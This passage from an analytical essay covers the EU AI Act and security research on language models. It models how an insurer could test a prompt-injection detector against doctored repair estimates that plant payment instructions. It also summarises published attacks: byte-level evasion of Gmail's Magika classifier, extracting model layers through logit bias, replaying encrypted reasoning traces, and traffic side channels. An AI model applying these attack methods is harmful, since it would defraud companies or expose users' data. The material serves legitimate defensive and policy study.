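The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* says that after release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also creates what is in effect a safe harbor for them. Developers may not take legal or technical action against evaluators for testing or publishing if they follow rules that include not deliberately disrupting the service and not using findings as threats. Evaluators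 must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

This is much stronger than most of the company policies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed in 2024. Its main limitation is that developers choose the evaluators. They must publish their selection criteria, which should make it harder to favour people they know. But this part of the Code doesn't protect a doctoral student who jailbreaks the public chatbot without applying first.

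### When the Act applies to researchers

Researchers may also have duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 2* contains two exemptions that matter to universities. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

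Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that researchers could lose this protection by publishing their work, because the first exemption mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. Under the Act, supplying a system for free can still count as placing it on the market if the supply is part of a commercial activity, so uploading a trained model to GitHub or Hugging Face might count. If the model were part of a high-risk system, the researchers could have to manage its risks, document its design and maintain it after publication, or face fines of up to €15 million.

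That would put researchers in an odd position, because conferences encourage them to release this material. A university might respond by publishing the paper but withholding the detector, which would leave the insurer with nothing to install.

The danger seems fairly small for the insurer's detector. Screening documents for hidden instructions isn't one of the listed high-risk uses, and the Act also exempts many systems under free and open-source licences. A university that gives software away may not be engaged in commercial activity either, though Wernick and Meding point out that the meaning of "commercial activity" is unclear. They also quote the Commission's view that the Act doesn't apply to research before a system is marketed. Their argument is stronger for work on face recognition, for example. A research group without a lawyer might still not be confident enough to rely on any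 of this.

The exclusion of real-world tests could have a larger effect on security research. Companies want to know how a defence performs on live traffic, but a university that tested one in a hiring system with real applicants couldn't rely on the exemption for work before release. The Act has separate rules for such tests, involving a testing plan, informed consent and regulatory oversight. These rules sensibly protect applicants, but they also give researchers more reason to use a benchmark instead.

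### Scoring papers against the Act

In *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026) tried to measure how far research falls short of the Act. From 125 search results, they selected 35 papers on language models in urban transport, covering uses such as traffic prediction and traffic light control. They scored each paper from 1 to 5 on eight requirements. A score of 1 meant the paper didn't mention the requirement, 3 meant a one-off test, and 5 meant the researchers had built the requirement fully into their development process.

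| Requirement | Article of the Act | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Defined measures of accuracy | 15 | 3.03 |
| Robustness and resistance to attack | 15 | 1.57 |
| Cybersecurity protection | 55 | 1.17 |
| Adversarial testing | 55 | 1.11 |
| Testing against attacks in realistic conditions | 9 and 60 | 1.09 |
| Measures to reduce risk | 55 | 1.06 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 50 | 1.03 |
| Summary of training data | 53 | 1.00 |

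Most of the papers measured accuracy and barely addressed the other requirements. Only two included any security measures in their systems. Thirteen (37%) released their code, close to the 40% that Olszewski and colleagues found for machine-learning papers at security conferences.

Conti and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is researchers' priorities, not technology. To show that compliance is feasible, they say a few papers reached the maximum score of 5, including on vulnerability testing. Their results for individual papers don't support this. The best paper averaged 3.67 on the three Article 55 requirements, with a standard deviation of 0.58, and the only whole-number scores that fit are 4, 4 and 3. The highest score for testing against realistic attacks was 3.

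These requirements may also be the wrong standard for judging papers. Four of the eight (the three from Article 55 and the one from Article 53) apply to developers of general-purpose models. More than half of the papers used models from the GPT family, and a team that uses GPT-4o to predict traffic can't publish a summary of OpenAI's training data. A requirement to mark AI-generated content has little relevance to a traffic forecast. Many of the systems presumably also qualify for the research exemptions.

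Conti and colleagues recognised part of this problem and left out duties such as human oversight and quality management because these belong to commercial deployment. The same reasoning applies to at least half of the requirements they kept. Their scale also gives a score of 1 both to a team that ignored a serious risk and to a team to which the requirement didn't apply. They don't say how many people scored each paper or how well the scorers agreed.

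The comparison within Article 15 is more useful. A city that wanted to control its traffic lights with one of these systems would probably find accuracy figures but very little about how the system behaves under attack, and would have to do nearly all of the security testing itself. But these papers are about transport, so they don't show whether research on AI security comes any closer to what the Act requires.

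### From an attack success rate to an audit file

To help a company comply with the Act, a paper needs to contain the facts the company would use, but it doesn't need to comply with the Act itself. The insurer's detector illustrates what these facts are.

Suppose the university reports that 40 of 100 doctored estimates led to a draft payment without the detector and 4 of 100 did with it. The insurer receives about 20 malicious documents a day. If they succeed at the same rates, the detector cuts fraudulent drafts from 8 a day to 0.8, leaving about 290 a year. If the employees who sign payments catch nine out of ten of those, the insurer still pays about 29 fraudulent claims a year. Its managers can compare that number with the cost of more staff or a better detector, which they could not do with the 4% rate alone.

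Next the insurer needs an acceptance criterion. Say it decides that no more than 2% of doctored estimates may lead to a draft payment, and that it wants 95% confidence in the result. The university's 4% is already too high, and with only 100 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. If no attack succeeds in n independent attempts, the insurer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2% once

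(1 − 0.02)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which requires 149 attempts. If four attacks succeed, it needs about 455.

The insurer has to choose the 2% figure itself, based on how much fraud it can afford, because neither the law nor the paper provides it. It should choose the figure before it sees the test results, or it may be tempted to pick whatever the detector achieved. It also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a detector that blocked every estimate would pass.

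The number of tries matters as well. If a fraudster can submit 25 differently worded estimates and each has an independent 4% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.04)²⁵ ≈ 64%.

If a paper reports only the rate per attempt, the insurer has to guess how many times the attacker tried. The insurer might limit resubmissions, but that limit would be a second control and need its own test.

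Then the insurer has to establish whether the university's test resembles its own system. Lin and colleagues offer a compact way to do this by describing any test as a list of seven parts:

E = ⟨A, C, M, T, V, B, H⟩.

In order, these are the task, the information available to the model, the model, its tools and permissions, the checks for success, the number of attempts allowed, and any human involvement. Two results are directly comparable only if the testers have controlled or analysed the differences between their lists. Lin and colleagues designed this for AI tools in software development, but it works just as well for claims. If the university used a different model and gave its assistant fewer tools besides the payment-drafting one, M and T differ, and the insurer can't simply copy the 4% into its file.

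| What the auditor asks | What the paper should supply | What the insurer must add |
|---|---|---|
| What is the risk? | What the attacker wants, knows and can change | Who sends it documents, and how much a successful fraud costs |
| What is the control? | Detector version, threshold and settings | Where it runs, and what happens after an alarm |
| What did you test? | Model snapshot, instructions, tools and permissions | The same details for its own assistant |
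| What counted as a successful attack? | A changed answer, an attempted payment or a completed draft | How each outcome could lead to a loss |
| How hard did the attacker try? | Number of attempts, retries, and whether the attacks were adaptive | New attacks on its own claim letters |
| Did the control pass? | Successes, failures and uncertainty, including for false alarms | Acceptance criteria set before the test |
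| Who is responsible? | Nothing | A named manager with authority to act |
| Is the evidence still current? | Results on several snapshots, if available | Logs, and a rule for when to test again |

The researchers had almost all the information in the middle column when they ran the experiment. Lin and colleagues include most of it in their minimum reporting protocol, and it would fill perhaps a page of an appendix.

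After its own test, the insurer might record the following. A claimant could plant instructions in a repair estimate and get a payment. Version 2.1 of the detector screens every estimate at a threshold of 0.8. On 3 March, the security team tested it with the assistant's current snapshot and 500 doctored estimates, including 200 adaptive attacks. Three of the 500 led to a draft payment, a rate of 0.6%. The true rate could be as high as 1.5%, which is within the 2% limit. The head of claims security is responsible for the detector and must repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or the detector.

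A good auditor would ask which three attacks succeeded. If all three were among the 200 adaptive ones, the success rate for a fraudster who knows about the detector could be as high as 3.8%, and the detector would fail. In that case, the overall figure passes only because the insurer combined hard tests with easy ones.

### Management standards, technical guides and mappings

Two widely used kinds of document cover different halves of that table. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls, assign responsibilities, keep records, carry out internal audits and correct problems. An outside body can certify that the organisation does so. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a technical reference and has no certification scheme. It classifies attacks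 by what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and discusses defences and their limitations.

The insurer could use the NIST guide to decide what to test and the ISO standard to decide who runs the test and what happens next. Neither would establish that 2% is the right limit. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 also doesn't show that a particular detector works, because an organisation can manage a weak control methodically. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also focuses on management. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

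Other documents map legal requirements to specific checks. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns the legal article of that name into actions, some of which are yes-or-no questions. These include whether the provider has documented the system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded tests of robustness under difficult conditions.

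Such a mapping is a convenient starting point, particularly for a small company, and can reveal that nobody has tested the system. But a provider could truthfully answer yes to both questions about a system that did very badly in its tests. For the answers to be useful as evidence, each question needs an acceptance criterion and a link to the test results.

A mapping of research findings to legal requirements can include defences that don't work. For example, a company could have listed Sabre, the defence that Carlini broke, beside the words "adversarial examples" in Article 15. Sabre was designed for that kind of attack and was supported by a peer-reviewed paper at a leading conference, but it didn't work. A mapping can show that a defence is relevant, but someone still has to check that it works and remove the entry if later research breaks it.

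### Does compliance help research reach products?

The best argument that legal requirements help security research reach production is that they create demand for it. A security team that likes a university's detector may struggle to get funding for it when the company has never noticed an attack. A legal duty to protect the system gives the team a reason to request the money that doesn't depend on past losses.

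The Code goes further for the most capable models, requiring developers to use evaluation methods that are at least "state of the art", which it defines as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. If a university publishes a much stronger way to test for jailbreaks, a developer that keeps using an old benchmark may find it hard to claim it meets this standard. Developers must also check outside sources, including research papers, for serious incidents.

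Incident reports could also eventually help academics build more realistic threat models. For a serious incident, the developer must describe the chain of events and analyse the causes, including the inputs involved and any safeguards that failed. But the reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, and the Act protects their confidentiality. Researchers would benefit only if these bodies published summaries without the sensitive details.

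The counterargument is that companies may document their security controls instead of improving them. Writing a report about an existing control is cheaper and more predictable than installing a new one. A company that has spent months documenting a mediocre detector also has a reason to keep it, because a replacement would need new tests and records. And if an auditor accepts a score on a public benchmark, few companies will volunteer for testing with adaptive attacks, which might make them look worse.

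The Code has provisions meant to prevent this. Developers have to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure, and they may use a different method if they can show that it is equally safe or safer and more efficient. The detail in their documents should be proportionate to the risk. These provisions will work only if the people who read the documents can tell a hard test from an easy one. A regulator without technical specialists can check little more than whether a report exists. The experts who chaired the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and to pay enough to attract leading specialists.

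It is too early to say which effect will be larger. The high-risk duties haven't begun, and the Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026. For a company like the insurer, the outcome probably depends on whether its auditor asks to see the failed attacks as well as the final percentage.

### Researchers as authors of standards

Researchers can influence legal and audit requirements by helping to write them. Independent experts from industry, academia and policy backgrounds led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter over nine months and revised it after comments from companies, civil society and other experts. METR (2025) has released a safety and security framework into the public domain, with sections on choosing evaluations, conducting them rigorously and working with external evaluators. Companies can copy any part of it, which makes it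 easier to adopt than most research artifacts.

Academics are probably most useful on test methods. They know how to design an adaptive attack, how many attempts are needed to support a claim, and how leaked test data can inflate a score. They are less well placed to set acceptance criteria, because a failure rate that is tolerable for a shopping assistant could be disastrous in a hospital. A standard could reasonably specify how to measure an attack success rate and require each company to justify the maximum rate it accepts.

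Work on standards committees takes a lot of time and may do less for a young researcher's career than another conference paper, so large companies can easily end up supplying most of the participants. Academics have their own interests too, since someone who has built a benchmark would naturally like a standard to require it. Standards also change slowly. The Code's chairs suggested reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, whereas attackers can change their methods in an afternoon. A standard could last much longer if it required testers to design new attacks against the current system instead of naming particular attacks, which will soon be out of date.

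## Cases in which academic findings changed deployed products

Research can also change a product directly, without going through a standard or regulator. Anyone who claims that AI security research fails to reach products has to account for the cases where it succeeded.

### Gmail's file classifier

Running every malware scanner on every Gmail attachment would be slow and expensive, so Gmail first does a quick check for known malware and then sends each file to a scanner that specialises in its type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs. Magika, a neural network that Google has also released to the public, is one of the tools that identify the file type. According to ITPro's *Magika, Google's new AI security tool, helps users identify malware*, Google runs it on hundreds of billions of files a week.

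If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the wrong scanner may examine it and miss the malware. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* examined how easily an attacker could cause this mistake. All ten researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and seven had co-written the paper that introduced Magika. The Gmail team gave them permission to test the live service, and they sent malware only to their own accounts.

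Researchers didn't need a surrogate model to attack Gmail's version of Magika, because the public version had the same weights. They used gradients to find the bytes that most influenced the model's output, which they could alter without damaging the file. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time in seven common file formats.

Gmail also checks file extensions, so to get malware through, the researchers removed ".pdf" from the file's name. They also chose a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed. The file arrived in their second account and could still open normally on a computer running Ubuntu. On some other systems, the recipient would have to restore the extension first, so it's hard to say how much harm real attackers could have done this way.

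Retraining Magika and keeping the new weights secret cut the success rate of ten-byte attacks from 90% to 35%. But an attacker could train several substitute models, look for changes that fooled all of them, and succeed almost as often as before. Having Magika read different parts of each file had the same weakness.

The researchers also tried adversarial training. Training the model to resist ten-byte changes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training it to resist 15-byte changes lowered it to below 90%. If real traffic resembled the test files, a loss of two percentage points would mean 2 billion more mistakes in every 100 billion files.

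The defence they chose scrambles a file's bytes before the model reads them. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes, from the beginning, middle and end of the file. The defended version divides these into 96 blocks of 16 bytes and scrambles each block with a secret key, using a single round of AES encryption. A model trained on scrambled bytes can still recognise file types, but an attacker without the key can't predict how changing a byte will affect the model's input. Standard AES uses at least ten rounds, but extra rounds made the model much less accurate because they also hid the patterns it needed.

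The researchers tested the defence against an attacker with 512 substitute models, each trained with a different key. Even when the attacker changed 50 bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, or under 28 hours of processor time per 100 billion files. According to Google's page for *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, the company has deployed the defence in Gmail.

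Measuring the defence by how many bytes an attacker must change probably makes it look stronger than it is. Attackers have little reason to care how many bytes they change, as the researchers acknowledge, and most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes. Altering a large number of bytes at random can still fool the defended model. An attacker who can test files against the deployed model also does better than one who relies on substitute models. But the researchers wanted to stop Magika from being the weakest part of Gmail's defences, which is a more realistic goal for a company than making it unbreakable.

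The fix also made Gmail harder for outsiders to study. Anyone can download the public version of Magika and the code for the defence, but the production model is now different and its key is secret, so a university can't check the 20% figure on the system Gmail uses.

### Changed interfaces at OpenAI and Google

Most researchers don't work for the company whose product they study. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024), by researchers from three universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describes a way to work out part of a closed model from its answers.

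A language model gives a score to every possible next token, and there may be 100,000 of them. It calculates all these scores from a much shorter internal list of h numbers. If g(p) is the internal list for a prompt p, and W is the table of weights in the model's last layer, then the scores are

z = W g(p).

The scores can vary in only h independent ways, where h is the model's width, no matter how many prompts someone tries. Counting those ways reveals h, which developers often keep secret. Further calculation recovers W in a transformed form.

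OpenAI's API showed customers only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting let them make chosen tokens more or less likely. By boosting a few tokens at a time, a customer could bring each one into the top five and work out its score. Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total.

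The researchers had asked for OpenAI's approval first. OpenAI confirmed their results, and the researchers deleted the data and agreed not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their blog post, which shares the paper's title, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. They notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it had nothing to fix.

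Both companies limited customers' ability to combine logit bias with reported probabilities. The attack is still possible, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that it costs ten times as much without that combination. On that estimate, the cost of extracting babbage's last layer would rise from $12 to $120, which would deter almost nobody. For one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it would rise from about $8,000 to $80,000.

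Some customers lost a capability they relied on. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that code from a month earlier no longer worked. Logit bias still influenced which token the model chose, but it no longer changed the reported probabilities. The user had been boosting a few tokens to see their probabilities. The insurer might have used the same trick to see how close its assistant was to choosing "refer" over "pay". OpenAI still offered logit bias in this restricted form in July 2026.

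### A report that worked the second time

Vendors don't always agree that there is anything to fix. Reasoning models write long notes before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide these notes, partly to stop competitors from training on them. To avoid storing the notes, the companies send them encrypted to the customer, whose software returns them with the next request.

In May 2026, a researcher named Green reported that these blocks also worked outside their original conversations. According to Green's account in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026), the providers' response did not acknowledge "any security implications arising from side channels or replay attacks".

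Panfilov and colleagues then found that a less protected model could reveal the hidden notes of a stronger model from the same company. This mattered for privacy because people publish logs of their work with AI agents without knowing what the encrypted notes in them contain. The team recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords, from 315,320 encrypted blocks in public files. Some of the information was missing from the visible conversations, possibly because users had deleted it before sharing them.

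The insurer could have made the same mistake. If it had removed claimants' bank details from its logs before sharing the logs with a university, the encrypted blocks might still have contained those details.

All the providers acknowledged the second report, and by August the attacks no longer worked. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to the providers' mitigations but don't describe them. Tying each block to one user and conversation would address the cause, but it could interfere with features such as switching models during a conversation. Training the weaker models to refuse such requests would be less disruptive, but someone might find a way around it.

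Evidence of leaked passwords may have persuaded the providers where a more technical argument had not. They may also have begun work after Green's report and needed two months to finish. The published account comes only from the researchers, so it can't settle whether either explanation is right.

### Partial fixes and refusals

Sometimes no complete fix is available. When a chatbot sends its answer a few words at a time, encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak*, two Microsoft researchers trained programs to recognise from these patterns whether someone had asked about money laundering. They then tried adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting extra packets. Each fix made the attack less effective, but none stopped it.

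These fixes would use extra data or make replies less smooth for every customer, which may help explain why some providers declined to act.

A provider could also question how serious the threat was. The researchers projected that for 17 of 28 models, an eavesdropper could identify 5% to 20% of the conversations about money laundering without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. But they had at most 11,716 unrelated questions for each model. By the 3/n rule, zero false alarms on that many questions would still allow a false positive rate of about 0.026%, or 2.6 false alarms for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, compared with at most 0.2 correct ones. Most of the conversations the eavesdropper flagged could therefore be unrelated. On the other hand, the attack improved with more training data, and a government could collect far more than two researchers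 did.

In August 2023, researchers from Google and five universities told OpenAI that they could get ChatGPT to repeat text from its training data. They published their findings about 90 days later. According to the news site SFGATE, one of its reporters could still reproduce the problem after publication.

Vendors can also accept a report without fixing the flaw, as in the study of leaked hidden instructions. OpenAI's argument that such problems have no direct fix is partly right, because a company can block one wording of an attack and still be vulnerable to the next. But it can reduce the damage, for instance by telling customers not to put secrets in those instructions.

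### Comparing the cases

| Case | Researchers' access | Contact with engineers | Cost of the fix | Deadline or public pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail's file classifier | Deployed weights, and permission to test Gmail | Very close; most had worked on Magika | Under a microsecond per file | None described | Researchers' own defence deployed |
| Extraction of a model's last layer | Public API, with OpenAI's permission | One co-author at OpenAI | Customers could no longer combine two features | 90 days | Google and OpenAI made the attack more expensive |
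| Hidden reasoning | Public APIs | Reports to vendors | Unknown | Passwords and personal data in public files | No action after the first report; attacks blocked after the second |
| *Whisper Leak* | Encrypted traffic from their own requests | Researchers worked at one of the vendors | Extra data or less smooth replies | Planned publication | Four vendors deployed partial fixes; others declined or didn't answer |
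| ChatGPT's training data | Public chatbot | Report to OpenAI | Unknown, but possibly retraining | About 90 days, then press coverage | Problem still reproducible after publication |

The Gmail defence, like Spotlighting, came from the adopting company's own researchers. So did RETVec, a way of processing text that helps Gmail recognise spam disguised with lookalike or invisible characters. 9to5Google reports that RETVec improved spam detection by 38% and greatly reduced computing costs. Google's security blog, quoted in *Gmail's AI-powered spam detection is its biggest security upgrade in years* (Amadeo, 2023), calls it "one of the largest defense upgrades in recent years". Those are Google's own claims, but a defence that saves money is easier to adopt than one that slows the product down.

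In these cases, university researchers influenced products more by showing that something was broken than by designing the fix, which the vendor chose and usually wrote.

The type of flaw also seems to matter. OpenAI learned about the training-data leak and the extraction attack within about four months of each other, and had roughly 90 days before publication each time. It responded to the extraction attack by separating two features of an interface, a fairly contained job, but at least part of the training-data problem remained. The deadlines were similar, so they can't explain the difference. Memorised text is spread through a model's weights, so fixing the leak may require retraining the model or continually adding filters.

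A few selected cases can't establish what causes a finding to reach production, because they are unusually well documented and several possible causes occur together. The Gmail researchers had access to the model, colleagues who could deploy a fix, and a defence that required very few resources, so nobody can say which was decisive. Separating these effects would require a record of many similar reports, including those that companies ignored.

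### Ways of reporting flaws

In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately and give the vendor time to fix it before they publish. This worked fairly well for the extraction attack. Both companies acted shortly before the 90-day deadline, which suggests it helped, though they may have needed that long to change an interface with so many users.

Publishing an attack before a fix is ready can help attackers. This is a serious concern when the fix requires retraining, because a 90-day deadline may be too short. But secrecy doesn't guarantee safety either. Another research group independently found the same extraction attack at about the same time, so criminals might have found it too. Researchers can reduce the danger by publishing a general description and withholding working code. The Gmail team did this but let universities request the code, so independent checks are slower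 but still possible.

A flaw may also affect companies that the researchers haven't tested. Carlini and colleagues notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked there. Panfilov and colleagues also contacted Microsoft and Hugging Face. Each team had to work out whom to tell. A shared system for reporting flaws could save this effort and reach smaller companies that researchers might overlook. It would need strict confidentiality, because a list of unfixed flaws would help attackers. None of these cases involved such a system, so its benefits are uncertain.

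The effect of bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, is also hard to assess from these cases. Carlini et al. and Panfilov et al. describe ordinary reports to vendors, which don't show whether payment would have led to faster fixes. A bounty might encourage people to report flaws they would otherwise ignore, but one that covers only separate bugs with a clear fix will exclude problems like memorised training data. A researcher worried about losing an account may care more about a safe harbor than a payment.

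Joint projects have the best results in these cases. OpenAI could confirm that Carlini and colleagues had found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which no outsider could have done. The Gmail researchers could reject a defence before anyone tried to install it if it reduced accuracy too much. But joint projects also give the company some control over what the public learns. OpenAI asked for the width to remain secret, and the Gmail team had to approve publication. Both conditions were reasonable, but they raise the same concern as a company's veto over an evaluator's report.

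### Defences that outsiders can't see

Companies publish few of their defences, so the literature may understate how much academic research they use. Zhang cites a review of model-extraction attacks whose authors were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of threat. Companies may have had no defences against those threats, or may have kept them private.

The extraction attack shows how easily a real defence can go unnoticed. OpenAI's *Changelog* has no entries between 9 February and 14 March 2024, so it doesn't mention the change of 3 March. Developers noticed because their programs behaved differently. In *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, one forum user connected the change with the research, after first linking to the wrong paper. If Carlini and colleagues hadn't published, the developers would have had no reason to think the change was a security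 fix.

The public knows about the Gmail defence because Google allowed its researchers to describe it. If the Gmail team had refused, Gmail would have been just as well protected, but a count of deployed defences would have been one lower.

In 15 surveys beyond the 16 reviews in the main count, Zhang found an average of 2.15 attack papers for each defence paper. Some of that gap may reflect companies' reluctance to publish defences rather than a shortage of them.

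None of this proves that companies have many hidden defences, since a company that has done nothing can also say that its security measures are confidential. People are also more likely to write up successful fixes, which biases the record in the other direction. The documented cases therefore give a minimum number of adoptions, but not the share of findings that companies adopt.

Vendors could make the record of such changes more complete without revealing much. OpenAI, for example, could have noted in its changelog that it had changed, for security reasons, how logit bias affects reported probabilities. Attackers would have learned little from this, since customers had worked out the change for themselves within about a month.
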